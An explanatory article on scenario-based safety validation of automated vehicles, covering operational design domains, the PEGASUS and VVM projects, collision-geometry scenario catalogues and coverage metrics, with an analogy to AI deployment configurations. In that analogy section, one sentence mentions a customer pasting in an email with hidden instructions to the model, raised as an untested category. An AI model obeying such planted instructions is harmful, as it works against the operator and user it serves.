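# Scenario-based coverage of operational design domains in autonomous vehicle validation, and what transfers to AI deployment configurations

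## Why test driving alone cannot show safety, and what scenarios offer instead

Scenario-based validation is a method for showing that an automated vehicle is safe enough to release. Engineers test the vehicle in a chosen set of traffic situations and then argue that this set represents whatever the vehicle will meet in the conditions they designed it for. The method gained ground in the 2010s because the obvious alternative, driving prototypes on public roads until the accident record is long enough to judge, could take decades or centuries. Most of the difficulty is in showing that the chosen situations are representative. Developers of AI models have a similar difficulty, since their customers run one model in far more settings than anyone can test.

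### Automated driving systems and their domains

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis, including steering, braking, watching the road and responding to events. This definition comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which the engineering association SAE International maintains jointly with the standards body ISO. SAE sorts driving automation into six levels. At Levels 0 to 2, a human drives and supervises any assistance features. From Level 3 upward, an ADS does all the driving. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system can bring the vehicle to a safe state without human help, and a Level 5 system can do so with no limit on where and when it drives.

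Below Level 5, every ADS has an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of operating conditions its developers designed it for. These can include the type of road, the weather, the time of day, the speed and the traffic. One of SAE's examples is a system that drives only on controlled-access motorways, in slow traffic and fair weather, where the lane markings are good. Another drives only on a single military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. An ODD's limits can allow brief lapses in these conditions. SAE also describes a motorway system whose ODD requires visible lane lines. If the lines are worn away for a short stretch, the system keeps driving by using its map or following the car ahead, and it asks the person in the driver's seat to take over only if the lines stay hidden for longer.

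Removing the driver changes what testing has to show. A manufacturer that tests a conventional car or a driver-assistance feature checks that a test driver can control it in a fairly small number of situations. For the rest, it relies on the customer's licence, adequate eyesight and years of experience of how other people behave in traffic. No licence certifies comparable abilities in an ADS, so its developer has to show that the system copes throughout the ODD, including in situations that nobody thought to test.

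### The distance problem

Suppose that a vehicle fails once every $D$ kilometres on average, at a constant rate, where a failure might be a collision, an injury or a death. The chance that it covers $s$ kilometres without any failure is then

$$P(\text{no failure}) = e^{-s/D}.$$

A developer wants to rule out a failure rate of one per $D$ kilometres or higher. The usual standard is 95% confidence, which means that a vehicle averaging one failure per $D$ kilometres would have at most a 5% chance of driving the test distance $s$ without failing. Setting $e^{-s/D} = 0.05$ gives $s = D \ln 20 \approx 3D$, so the vehicle has to drive about three times the benchmark distance without a failure.

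Simon Burton, then in charge of vehicle systems safety at the supplier Bosch, worked through an example in the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020). He used German crash statistics, which gave a mean distance of 3.85 million km between collisions, and calculated that 11.6 million collision-free test kilometres would be needed. A company could drive that far in about four months with a hundred cars running day and night at 25 mph (40 km/h).

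Deaths are far rarer than collisions, so the mileage required rises in proportion. *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, starts from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. It treats each mile as a separate trial with reliability $R$, so confidence $C$ requires $n = \ln(1-C)/\ln(R)$ failure-free miles. For 95% confidence, this is 275 million miles, again three times the average distance per death. The same hundred cars would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

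Even that is a lower bound, because it assumes a perfect record. A vehicle exactly as safe as the benchmark passes the test only one time in twenty, by design. A vehicle twice as safe passes about 22% of the time ($e^{-3/2}$), and it must be more than four times as safe to have an even chance. A developer who expects some failures but still wants a good vehicle to pass has to drive much further. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that a fleet whose death rate equals the human one must drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate that rate to within 20%. This would involve about 96 deaths and take the hundred cars some 400 years.

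PEGASUS was a research project of German carmakers, suppliers and institutes that set out to develop generally accepted methods for approving highly automated vehicles. It ran from January 2016 to June 2019, according to the German Aerospace Center (DLR) in *PEGASUS*. The project's partners estimated that proving an automated motorway function safe by test driving would take several hundred million kilometres if judged by accidents with injuries, and almost 10 billion if judged by fatal accidents. PEGASUS (2019), a conference presentation of the project, gives a test distance of 6.14 billion km, based on 614 million km between fatal accidents on German motorways and the aim of halving the human risk at 95% confidence.

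The factor here is ten rather than three, which makes sense if the vehicle really is twice as safe as human drivers and the test has to show that it is better than they are. Over 6.14 billion km, human drivers would have ten fatal accidents on average and the automated vehicle five. The difference starts to show at roughly that distance, although a vehicle no better than human drivers would still have five or fewer fatal accidents about 7% of the time. Motorways are the easiest place to automate driving, but they are also among the safest places for people to drive, so showing an improvement there takes more test driving. On all German roads together, there was one fatal accident about every 210 million km in 2012. The distance between fatal accidents on motorways is about three times as long, so the test needs about three times as much driving.

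All this evidence applies only to the version of the vehicle that was tested. The calculation assumes that every kilometre carries the same risk, and a software change may raise or lower that risk, so the old version's clean kilometres can't be counted towards the new one. As Burton points out, every change to the function or its environment means starting again. If a team finds and repairs a fault after 8 million of its 11.6 million km, the car is probably safer, but the count returns to zero. If the team releases new software more often than every four months, its hundred cars will never complete even the test for collisions.

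This standard is arguably too strict, since nobody judges a car purely by its mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety specialists, a researcher who reworked the RAND calculation with colleagues notes that developers take many precautions before a vehicle reaches the road. The realistic question is how much safe driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify. The group has since extended this reasoning to changes in the car or its use, so a developer with good reasons to think a change harmless need not discard all the earlier evidence. The researcher still concludes that strong claims are hard to prove, and that confidence after a period of safe operation depends heavily on the confidence one could have beforehand, which has to come from something other than miles driven.

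### What a scenario is

Most motorway kilometres are uneventful, so distance driven is weak evidence of safety. Testers who want to know how an automated driving system reacts when another car cuts in front of it can stage that event a thousand times in a simulator or on a test track instead of waiting for it to happen. In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) describe this approach as deliberately varying the vehicle's operating scenarios. They offer it as the alternative to a distance-based proof of safety, which they consider economically unacceptable at the higher levels of automation.

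A scenario is a sequence of traffic scenes over time. Menzel and colleagues distinguish three levels of detail, and a cut-in on a motorway illustrates them well:

- The functional scenario is a description in words: "on a two-lane motorway, a car in the left lane moves into the right lane, closely ahead of the automated vehicle".
- The logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and ranges. The automated vehicle might travel at 60 to 130 km/h and the other car likewise, with a gap of 5 to 100 metres between them when the lane change begins, and the lane change might last 2 to 6 seconds.
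- The concrete scenario has one value for each parameter: 110 km/h for the automated vehicle, 90 km/h for the other car, a gap of 20 metres and a lane change of 3 seconds.

In that concrete scenario the gap closes at 20 km/h, or about 5.6 metres per second, so the two cars would collide after 3.6 seconds if neither changed speed. Engineers use this time, called the time to collision, as one measure of criticality, meaning how close a scenario comes to harm.

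The three levels exist because scenarios have different uses. Experts discussing hazards need ordinary language. Engineers writing technical requirements need the ranges of speeds and gaps over which the system must work. A test bench needs exact values so that the test can be repeated. A logical scenario can also include how often each value occurs in real traffic, and conditions that link parameters, such as that an overtaking car must be faster than the one it passes.

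The levels are not as clearly separated as their definitions suggest. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes concrete scenarios that fix a set of attributes from those that fix whole trajectories. The distinction matters for the cut-in because the automated vehicle can brake, so two runs with identical starting values can unfold differently depending on the software under test.

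Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* that a concrete scenario becomes a test case once it has a pass/fail criterion. For the cut-in, the criterion might be that the cars do not touch and that the automated vehicle restores a safe distance within a set number of seconds. Burton lists the definition of "pass" among the main problems of testing automated driving, since nobody has a detailed specification of correct behaviour for every condition.

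A scenario category is a class of similar scenarios, such as all cut-ins. A car ahead that brakes hard belongs to another category, and a pedestrian on the hard shoulder to a third. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025) defines coverage as the extent to which a set of scenarios addresses a given ODD. Coverage always depends on how somebody has divided the domain into categories. A test suite that covers every category on a list of twenty may miss many of the categories on a list of two hundred for the same motorway.

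### Why nobody can test every scenario

Testers cannot run every concrete scenario, because the number of combinations grows too quickly with the number of parameters. The cut-in above has four parameters, and ten values for each would give 10,000 combinations, which a simulator can easily run. But four parameters are too few. Road curvature, lane width, surface grip, rain, the height of the sun and the position of a third car may all matter. Adding these six makes ten parameters, and ten values for each would give $10^{10}$, or ten billion, concrete scenarios.

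Ten billion simulations of one second each would keep a single computer busy for more than 300 years. Ten thousand computers could finish in under two weeks, but each further parameter multiplies the total by ten. Weber, Frerichs and Eberle, in *Which scenarios need to be tested to ensure automated driving safety*, a presentation from the carmaker Opel, put the size of the cut-in scenario at about $8 \times 10^{23}$, a figure they credit to Amersbach and Winner. Running that many simulations at a billion per second would take around 25 million years, for one category of scenario. Weber and colleagues add that concentrating on critical scenarios reduces the effort but still leaves more than existing capacity can handle.

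Even if someone ran the whole grid, it would not be exhaustive. Speed is continuous, and ten evenly spaced values between 60 and 130 km/h lie almost 8 km/h apart, so the tests would miss a fault that appears only between 101 and 105 km/h. Neurohr and colleagues observe that any such division into steps leaves gaps in which safety violations can go undiscovered. Testers usually assume that a vehicle that copes at 99 and 107 km/h will also cope at speeds in between. This is reasonable for the mechanics of braking, but much less so for a camera system that relies on machine learning, because small changes in the input can make it misclassify what it sees.

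Showing safety through scenario testing alone would, like test driving, take more testing than is feasible. But scenario testing lets developers choose where to focus their effort, and they then have to defend that choice. *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* concludes that validation therefore needs a coverage criterion that all the parties involved accept.

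Any such defence has to show that the list includes every relevant category of scenario and that the developer has tested each category enough.

Whether the list of scenario categories is complete and whether each category has been tested enough are separate questions, and work on one does little to answer the other. If nobody listed falling loads, a million simulated cut-ins will not show how the vehicle responds to a mattress falling off a lorry. Neurohr and colleagues hold that experts cannot guarantee a complete list however systematically they work, and that recorded traffic data helps only where the relevant phenomena have left traces in it. A list can also go out of date as new kinds of vehicle appear, traffic rules change, or human drivers adapt to the automated cars around them. On testing within each category, Menzel and colleagues noted in 2018 that there were systematic ways to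 pick values from the parameter ranges, but no accompanying method for determining a meaningful test coverage.

Standards and regulations now build on the same approach. ISO 21448 is the international standard for hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a sensor misreading a scene. *SOTIF-Compliant Scenario Generation* (2023) reports that the standard requires scenario-based testing but suggests no practical way to do it effectively. Under UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, the developer writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In June 2026 a UN forum approved global rules for automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), they were expected to take effect within about a month, but a notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on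 30 July gives governments six months to object to the draft Regulation No. 185.

### The same two questions for an AI model

For a general-purpose AI model, the equivalent of the road is its deployment configuration. This consists of the operator prompt (the standing instructions from the business that deploys it), the tools it can use, the sources from which it retrieves information, its memory of earlier conversations and any fine-tuning, meaning extra training for the task. An airline might deploy a language model for customer service, with an operator prompt instructing it to be brief and keep to the airline's business. The model could have tools for rebooking flights and issuing refunds, access to a company database of fare rules, a memory of each customer's past complaints and fine-tuning on old transcripts. A law firm could use the same model at the same time with an entirely different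 configuration.

These choices multiply, just as the parameters of the cut-in do. If an operator can switch each of twenty tools on or off, there are more than a million possible sets of tools, even before counting different prompts and databases. The model's developer cannot test them all, and good behaviour in one configuration is not direct evidence about another, much as a clean record on dry motorways is weak evidence about driving in snow.

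The developer therefore has to choose what to test and defend that choice on the same two points: whether each category has enough tests, and whether the list of categories is complete. Suppose the airline's assistant has passed thousands of tests with refund requests. That may be enough for that category until the airline switches on memory or adds a payment tool. But a customer may paste in an email that contains hidden instructions to the model. If that kind of input isn't on the list, the refund tests don't show whether the assistant can handle it safely, however many there were.

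## Describing the domain and deriving the list of scenarios

A list of scenarios is complete only relative to the domain it is meant to cover. For an automated vehicle that domain is the ODD, so developers describe the ODD first and derive the scenarios from it. The PEGASUS partners developed a workable procedure for doing this on motorways, and the successor project VVM extended it to cities. Neither project settled how to tell whether the resulting list is long enough.

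### Writing down the ODD

ISO 34503, the international standard for specifying an ODD, sorts operating conditions into three groups. Scenery is the fixed surroundings, such as road type, lanes, junctions, tunnels and roadworks. Environmental conditions are weather, light, airborne particles such as smoke, and connectivity, for instance whether satellite positioning works. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself, with attributes such as traffic density and speed. For each attribute, the developer states which values the system is designed for and which it is not.

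The use case that PEGASUS chose is a good model for an example. It was a Level 3 "highway chauffeur" for motorways and similar roads with lane markings, at 0 to 130 km/h. The system follows traffic through stop-and-go jams, changes lanes and brakes in an emergency. The partners listed construction sites, motorway exits and extreme weather separately from this basic function. An ODD for an imaginary system of this kind might read:

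| Group | Permitted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Motorways with separate carriageways, two or more lanes in each direction and visible markings | Roadworks, toll plazas, entry and exit ramps |
| Environmental conditions | Day and night; rain up to 10 mm/h; above 3 °C | Snow, ice, fog with visibility under 150 m |
| Dynamic elements | Cars, lorries, buses and motorcycles at any density; own speed 0 to 130 km/h | Police officers directing traffic by hand |
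| Linked conditions | In rain above 2 mm/h, own speed up to 100 km/h | |

The table does not mention hail, so its author still has to decide whether unlisted conditions count as permitted or excluded. Excluded conditions can also arise while the system is running. A driver can leave the system switched off when it snows, but a police officer may step onto the carriageway at any moment. The vehicle has to handle that safely, so the list of scenarios should also include situations at the edge of the ODD.

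The ODD therefore needs a rule for leaving it. In the example, the vehicle could slow to 100 km/h when the rain passes 2 mm/h and ask the driver to take over when it passes 10 mm/h. If the driver does not respond, it could stop on the hard shoulder. In *Scenario-based Verification and Validation of Automated Transportation Systems*, Neurohr and Möhlmann (2022) use monitors on board the vehicle to trigger such fallbacks. The monitor must first detect the change, so a rainfall limit is of little use to a car that cannot measure rainfall. When VVM ended, *VV Methods Safety Assurance Position Paper* (Galbas, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) still said that Level 4 driving needs better algorithms for recognising whether the vehicle is inside its ODD.

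They also distinguish the ODD from the operational domain, the real setting in which the vehicle will run. The example ODD excludes ice, but an Alpine motorway in January can be icy. The more the two differ, the more often the vehicle reaches its limits and has to hand over control or stop.

### How PEGASUS turned a use case into tests

PEGASUS had 17 partners, a budget of about €34.5 million and some 149 person-years of work. One of the questions the partners asked was how to ensure that the relevant test runs are complete. Their method leads from the use case to a safety argument and starts with two kinds of input. The first is requirements from laws, standards and guidelines, from which engineers derive pass criteria. The second is data on traffic situations from test drives, driving simulators, accident records and long-term recordings of ordinary people driving.

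Software converts the recordings into a common format, calculates measures such as time to collision, and assigns each stretch of driving to a logical scenario. The resulting database holds the logical scenarios, their parameter ranges and, where the data allows, how often each value occurs. According to a presentation of the database by Zlocki (2019), recordings of normal traffic can help check whether the description of the scenarios is complete, and can show how often the scenarios occur and how well human drivers cope with them.

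To describe every situation in the same way, the project used a model with six layers. A car approaching the tail of a traffic jam illustrates them:

- Layer 1 is the road itself, here three lanes in a curve with a radius of 700 metres.
- Layer 2 is the traffic infrastructure, such as a 100 km/h sign and the crash barriers.
- Layer 3 holds temporary changes to the road and its infrastructure. Roadworks might add yellow lane markings that contradict the white ones.
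- Layer 4 contains the movable objects and what they do: the approaching car and the slow queue.
- Layer 5 is the environment. Summer rain belongs here, although it also reduces the grip of the road in Layer 1.
- Layer 6 is digital information, such as map data or a radio warning from a vehicle further ahead.

The boundaries between the layers have shifted. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) traces the model back to a four-layer version and reports that later authors moved items around, sometimes in conflicting ways. Lane markings began in Layer 1 and moved to Layer 2 in PEGASUS. Scholtes and colleagues returned them to Layer 1, together with permanent traffic signs, which leaves Layer 2 for roadside structures, a larger concern in cities. Two companies using different versions would put the same speed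 sign in different layers, which would affect any count of how much of each layer their tests cover.

The model is also deliberately limited to what an observer could physically see or measure. It excludes goals and norms, so testers need the requirements to judge whether the approaching car behaved correctly.

PEGASUS gives ranges for ten parameters of the traffic jam scenario. The lanes are 2 to 4 metres wide, the car approaches at 80 to 130 km/h from a distance of 50 to 300 metres, the queue moves at 0 to 30 km/h, and up to 10 mm of rain falls per hour. The other five are the radius of the curve, the positions of the sign and the tail of the jam, the temperature, and the size of the raindrops. One concrete scenario has the car at 100 km/h, 200 metres from a queue moving at 30 km/h. The gap closes at 70 km/h, so the car has about 10 seconds before it reaches the queue.

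At the extremes of the parameter ranges, a car doing 130 km/h is 50 metres from a stationary queue. Even with no reaction time, full braking on dry tarmac would take about 66 metres, so no car could pass that test by braking. "No collision" is therefore too crude as the only pass criterion. Neurohr and colleagues report that PEGASUS proposed evaluating each test in four stages: safety distances, absence of collision, causality and mitigation. These stages help distinguish a car that caused a crash from one that could only soften it.

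The test concept divides the work among three settings, including simulation and the proving ground. Simulation covers all the logical scenarios and varies their parameters automatically to find critical cases. Engineers then drive a selection of concrete scenarios on the proving ground with a real vehicle and compare the results with the simulation. They also run hand-picked tests there, such as those that regulations or consumer ratings prescribe. How efficiently the parameter ranges can be searched depends largely on whether small changes in a parameter produce only small changes in behaviour.

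Test drivers on public roads follow guidelines on route, weather and time of day, but their drives are not directly linked to the catalogue of logical scenarios. Anything that surprises them goes back into the database and the simulator. A simulator can vary only the categories it has been given, so these surprises are the method's best chance of revealing a missing category.

Hungar (2018), in *Formalizing scenarios for safety testing*, showed how the results might be combined into an overall risk. His chart has one row for each hazard, such as an obstruction, a cut-in, an overtaking manoeuvre or a lane violation. Each row receives a value for exposure, criticality and severity, and the sum of the rows gives the total risk. The total is correct only if the list is complete, because a hazard without a row adds nothing to the sum and the vehicle therefore looks safer than it is.

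The test results finally go into a safety argument. Roland Galbas, one of the editors of VVM's position paper, lists the argument's five layers: an acceptance model at the top, then the top-level safety goals, the logical structure, the actions, methods and tools, and the evidence. A claim such as "the car handles cut-ins at least as well as a human driver" would need a goal above it that explains why it matters and test results below it that support it. *Project Pegasus*, in the trade publication elektroniknet, describes the end product as a recommendation on release.

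That description overstates what the argument could show. In Bosch's final report on its share of the project, Speh, Brade and colleagues (2020) recall repeatedly having to correct, in meetings and talks, some partners' belief that the argument proved the tested vehicle was safe. The argument instead gives reasons to believe that the method is suitable for producing such a proof for a motorway system.

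### A closed list from collision geometry

A database needs categories to sort recordings into. Categories drawn up from experience tend to overlap, so that the same event fits two of them. Engineers in PEGASUS therefore derived categories from the geometry of a collision, an approach that Neurohr and colleagues call the challenger framework. It works with Layer 4, the moving objects.

The automated vehicle drives straight ahead at constant speed, and an object called the challenger will collide with it unless the vehicle departs from its plan. The challenger is usually another vehicle, but it can also be heavy cargo lying in the road, and it need not be to blame. Two facts define a base scenario: which part of the automated vehicle the collision would strike (front, rear or side), and which of eight positions around the vehicle the challenger started from.

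For a frontal collision, this leaves three cases. The challenger may already be ahead in the same lane and moving more slowly. It may be ahead in a neighbouring lane and move into the vehicle's lane. Or it may start beside or behind the vehicle and pass it before ending up in front. Starting beside and starting behind count as one case because the challenger has to go through the space alongside the vehicle either way.

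Three areas of impact and eight starting positions give at most 24 combinations, and merging the equivalent ones leaves fewer. More driving data cannot add to the list, because the three areas cover every part of the vehicle that can be struck and the eight positions surround it completely. The list covers even objects that nobody considered when drawing it up. For example, a mattress that falls off a lorry counts as a challenger ahead in the same lane.

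Other objects enter a base scenario through the part they play:

- An action constraint blocks a way out. The automated vehicle could avoid a braking car by changing lanes, but a lorry is alongside. The framework has five types: an object in front, behind or to the side, a complete blockage to the side, and a blockage with a usable gap.
- A dynamic occlusion hides the challenger for a time. A van ahead changes lanes and reveals a stationary car.
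- A causal chain explains why the challenger moves. A car in the next lane swerves because the one in front of it has braked, and an attentive system could have seen that coming.

Describing roles instead of individual vehicles greatly reduces the amount of testing. Three cars in the next lane with four parameters each would add twelve parameters. If only the gap between them matters, two parameters are enough, its position and its length. At ten values per parameter, this reduces the number of combinations from a trillion to a hundred.

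The geometry gives a complete list because it covers only collisions between two objects travelling in the same direction on the same carriageway. It excludes junctions and single-vehicle crashes, such as skidding off the road. The basic catalogue also assumes that the automated vehicle holds its course, so the vehicle's own lane changes and braking need further work. Situations with several challengers at once do too.

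The framework's largest omission is perception. It determines occlusion by drawing lines on a flat plan, regardless of which sensors the car has. It has a category for the mattress but doesn't cover whether the camera recognises one. If a car mistakes the shadow of a bridge for an obstacle and brakes hard, the following car may become a challenger from behind. The catalogue includes that rear collision but not the perception error that caused it.

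ISO 34502, the international standard on scenario-based safety evaluation, derives scenarios from what can disturb the driving task. Perception disturbances, such as low sun shining into a camera, impair what the vehicle senses and can make it detect an obstacle that isn't there. Traffic disturbances come from the behaviour of other road users and include cut-ins and most of the base scenarios. Vehicle-control disturbances affect the car's motion, as when a gust of wind pushes it or a patch of ice makes it skid.

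The drawback is that the list is no longer closed. There are only eight positions around a car, but the ways of confusing a camera have no fixed limit and vary from camera to camera. A radar will have different weaknesses. The headings can also overlap. Galbas and colleagues give the example of a pothole that shakes the camera and so reduces the quality of recognition. This involves the road, the vehicle's motion and perception, so testing each kind of disturbance separately could miss it.

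### VVM and the search for causes

The Verification and Validation Methods (VVM) project ran from July 2019 to June 2023 with 23 partners. Galbas gives its use case as Level 4 and 5 driving in cities. The geometric approach of counting positions around a car does little to organise urban traffic, where vehicles meet at any angle, pedestrians step off the pavement, and right of way depends on signs and signals.

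The project addressed this through criticality analysis, a search for the causes that make situations dangerous. Neurohr and Möhlmann describe the aim as mapping a domain of infinite dimensions onto a finite, manageable set of items that explain how critical situations arise. Galbas (2020) presents the work as a loop. Analysts begin with a phenomenon that experts or accident data link to danger. They propose a causal relation, check its plausibility with simulations and data, and move on to the next phenomenon. To close the loop, they test for convergence by checking whether the analysis has explained all the relevant phenomena in the database.

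Suppose accident records suggest that parked vans are dangerous, possibly because they hide pedestrians until a car is too close. If someone steps out 15 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h, and the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s², it needs about 19 metres to stop and hits them. At 30 km/h it needs less than 9 metres. The danger comes from the combination of a short sight line and speed, and a hedge, a bus or a skip could block the view just as a van does. One causal relation therefore replaces a separate list entry for each kind of obstacle. The developer can also infer from it that the car should slow down wherever its view is blocked.

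The researchers write such relations down as "abstract scenarios", formal descriptions that specify only the relevant conditions and that both people and software can read. An abstract scenario for the parked van would require a hidden pedestrian and a minimum speed but would not mention the weather, so it would include infinitely many concrete scenarios, in rain or sunshine.

The convergence test is limited because it refers only to phenomena in the database. If the database contains no electric scooters, it can be fully explained without mentioning them. Neurohr and Möhlmann accept that any set of scenarios is incomplete, and they want monitors in the vehicle to detect novelties that point to missing scenarios.

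VVM's closing claims are bolder. Galbas and colleagues define "core scenarios" as a minimal set of non-overlapping logical scenarios that together represent the ODD "sufficiently" completely. They intend to support this with three arguments: a method for describing the elements of the ODD, a formal proof that the method can generate a sufficiently complete model, and a validation step in real traffic which shows that no unknown scenario turns up. The position paper does not include the proof or specify how complete is sufficient. The validation step would be the most persuasive argument, but its strength depends on how long the vehicles drove without encountering a new scenario, and the paper sets no figure for that.

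The same paper reports that its approach still lacks a way to include in the safety case those combinations of factors that are each improbable but may matter a great deal together. It also lacks methods for aggregating the risks of individual scenarios into one estimate for the whole ODD. Its techniques for specifying how the car should behave have been tried on only a limited set of example scenarios. Understanding causes makes the list of scenarios shorter and easier to defend, but it does not remove the need to show that no important cause is missing.

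### What expert lists and data lists take for granted

Every list of scenarios comes from experts, data or both. Experts can work from laws, specifications and safety analyses, and can include events that no one has yet recorded. Data can reveal events that no expert would have thought of and show how often they occur. Neurohr and colleagues examined what each approach must assume.

Experts can overlook whole phenomena, although an explicit model of the domain makes such gaps easier to see. According to the paper, they can also miss combinations. An expert may know that low sun, a wet road and a white lorry are each a problem without ever considering all three at once. The paper therefore recommends supporting experts with software that can go through the combinations of known factors, but such software cannot supply a factor that nobody entered.

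A list derived from data depends on more assumptions. The recordings must come from places that represent the intended ODD. The sensors must be accurate enough, and someone must have decided in advance which objects and relations to record. Any frequencies must hold beyond the stretch of road where the team measured them. For instance, a team that films traffic with a drone will have little footage from storms, because the drone stays on the ground. Braking on flooded roads would therefore look rare in the team's data.

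These are matters of judgement, so a data-driven list still depends on experts. They choose the locations and instruments, and if they extend the data set, they have to argue that the new recordings will help. Many teams openly combine the two approaches. Experts may define the categories and take the frequencies from data, or start from recorded events and sort them into categories afterwards. The challenger framework suits the first method well because its categories come from geometry, and recordings show how often and how closely cars cut in.

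Even with the combination, according to Neurohr and colleagues, the developer must either provide evidence that the classification is complete or give reasons for leaving some classes out. A complete classification does not by itself reduce testing, since it only divides the same space into parts. Leaving parts out does reduce testing, but each omission needs an argument. For the imaginary motorway system above, a developer could leave out pedestrian crossings because motorways have none, but leaving out pedestrians would be a mistake, since people get out of broken-down cars.

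### What PEGASUS delivered, and what it left open

PEGASUS produced a working process for getting from recorded traffic to test results. It included shared formats for data and scenarios, a database, and a test concept that combined simulation with proving-ground and road tests. Bosch contributed simulation models of radar and camera sensors.

Bosch also had the task of finding the method's limits. In its final report, Speh and colleagues examined whether the assumptions behind each component of the method hold, from gathering information to evaluating tests. They looked for two kinds of failure. "Unused evidence" is a test result that the team could have obtained but did not. An "unfounded argument" is a claim that goes further than its evidence. For example, if engineers simplify an accident while reconstructing it, the car may pass the easier version, and the safety argument will then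 include the unfounded claim that the car would have avoided the real accident.

Every component was open to at least one of these failures. The authors say the gathered information is incomplete because the vehicle drives in an open and changing world. They recommend continued observation, so the list is never finished. Test selection has a similar weakness because it assumes that scenarios fall into classes whose members are equivalent, so that one can represent the rest. If the classes are wrong, a dangerous scenario can go untested because a harmless one was chosen to represent it. The authors suggest checking the classes by using the unselected scenarios when varying the tests.

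The filter for critical situations can miss risks that automation itself creates, because it picks out recordings in which human drivers came close to an accident. An automated car that brakes for a shadow turns a harmless situation into a dangerous one, but nothing in the earlier recording would have marked that situation as critical. Speh and colleagues conclude that developers must not use the filter to look for such risks. They write that the method as a whole helps only indirectly to find the conditions that trigger these failures, for instance when a scenario drawn by chance from the database happens to expose one. It is much better at describing triggers that are already known.

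Comparison with human drivers has limits too. If a recording shows that a person handled a near-accident, the automated vehicle should handle it as well. But if engineers change the speed or the gap, nobody knows whether the person would still have coped. As far as the project knew, human performance in one situation did not generalise to variations of it, so varied scenarios could not support the comparison. The partners also left out misuse of the system and handovers between car and driver, even though a Level 3 system depends on handovers whenever it reaches the edge of its ODD.

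The move to simulation also meant that engineers needed a measure of how faithful the simulation was, so they could decide whether a test could run on a computer. No such measure existed for sensor models, simulations or emulators, and Speh and colleagues report that the project could not solve this problem. Even a complete list of scenarios would not help if the simulated camera detected a wet road better than the real one.

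They judged the method coherent overall, despite its gaps. Missing evidence can often be gathered later through experience, as long as its absence only makes the assessment more cautious than necessary. But they consider it inadmissible to use the method for release decisions while relying on experience to resolve unfounded arguments. If such doubts remain, they warn, the method would systematically accept vehicles whose risks are unacceptable.

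## Measuring how much of the domain the scenarios cover

A developer with a written ODD and a database of recorded scenarios still needs to know how well the database represents the ODD. Coverage measures express this as a percentage, which helps the developer decide where to collect more data and when to stop. The percentage depends on the chosen categories, so the same recordings scored from 26% to 100% in one experiment.

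### What a usable measure needs

Coverage measurement comes from software testing, where engineers measure what share of a program's lines or branches their tests have executed. Traffic, unlike a program, has no known total to measure against. In 2015, Alexander, Hawkins and Rae, at the University of York, set two requirements for measuring how thoroughly testers have examined an autonomous robot. The measure must be a percentage, and 100% must be achievable under realistic conditions. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) applies both requirements to automated driving.

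Kilometres driven and the number of simulated scenarios don't measure coverage because neither has an upper limit. A team that has driven two million kilometres can't tell what share of the domain it has covered. The total number of failures is unknown, so a team that has found 40 can't tell whether 5 or 500 remain. The share of all concrete scenarios tested isn't useful either, because it would always be close to zero.

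Some measures meet the first condition but not the second. De Gelder and colleagues' 2025 review of scenario metrics describes one by Glasmacher and co-workers, which represents each recorded scenario as an ellipsoid in the space of its parameters, such as speed and gap. The measure divides the volume the ellipsoids fill by an estimate of the volume that scenarios could fill. The curve behind that estimate reaches 100% only with infinite data, so a team at 93% has no natural stopping point.

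The two conditions also don't specify what to count. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) distinguishes scenarios, which develop over time, from situations. One definition limits a situation to the arrangement before a simulation starts, so a car waiting in the next lane is the same situation whether it later cuts in or stays where it is.

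### Four measures for recorded driving

De Gelder and colleagues distinguish between how well the collected scenarios cover the relevant aspects of the ODD and how well they cover what the recordings contain. The second matters because the software that extracts scenarios from raw driving data can miss whole stretches of it. Tag-based coverage measures coverage of the ODD, and the other three measures apply to the recordings.

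Tags are labels, such as "rain" or "lorry", that engineers attach to a scenario. They should follow from the ODD description, and the standard ISO 34504 lists suitable ones. Let $p$ be the number of tags, $q$ the number of scenario categories, and $N(L,C)$ the number of scenarios in category $C$ that have tag $L$. If the developer wants $n$ examples of every pairing, then

$$\text{tag-based coverage} = \frac{\sum_{C}\sum_{L} \min\big(N(L,C),\, n\big)}{n\,p\,q}.$$

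Suppose an imaginary database has three tags and two categories, with these counts:

| | Vehicle cuts in | Vehicle ahead brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 14 | 6 |
| Night | 10 | 25 |
| Lorry involved | 3 | 40 |

With $n = 10$, each cell counts at most ten scenarios, so the cells contribute 10, 6, 10, 10, 3 and 10, for a total of 49 out of a possible 60, or 82%. Because of the cap, the 30 surplus braking scenarios with a lorry can't make up for the seven missing cut-ins. The score also depends on the choice of $n$. The same table scores 100% at $n = 1$ and 41% at $n = 40$.

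Time-based coverage with $n = 1$ is the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario. If $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of moments and $M(t)$ the number of scenarios under way at moment $t$, then

$$\text{Coverage}_{T}(n) = \frac{1}{n\,|\mathcal{T}|} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \min\big(n, M(t)\big).$$

Scenarios can overlap, for instance when the car ahead brakes while another overtakes. A developer can allow for this by setting $n$ higher than one.

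Actor-based coverage looks at other road users. The developer first defines a set $\mathcal{A}$ of relevant ones, perhaps every vehicle that comes within 50 metres. If $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of those that take part in at least one scenario, then

$$\text{Coverage}_{A}(\mathcal{A}) = \frac{|\mathcal{A} \cap \mathcal{B}|}{|\mathcal{A}|}.$$

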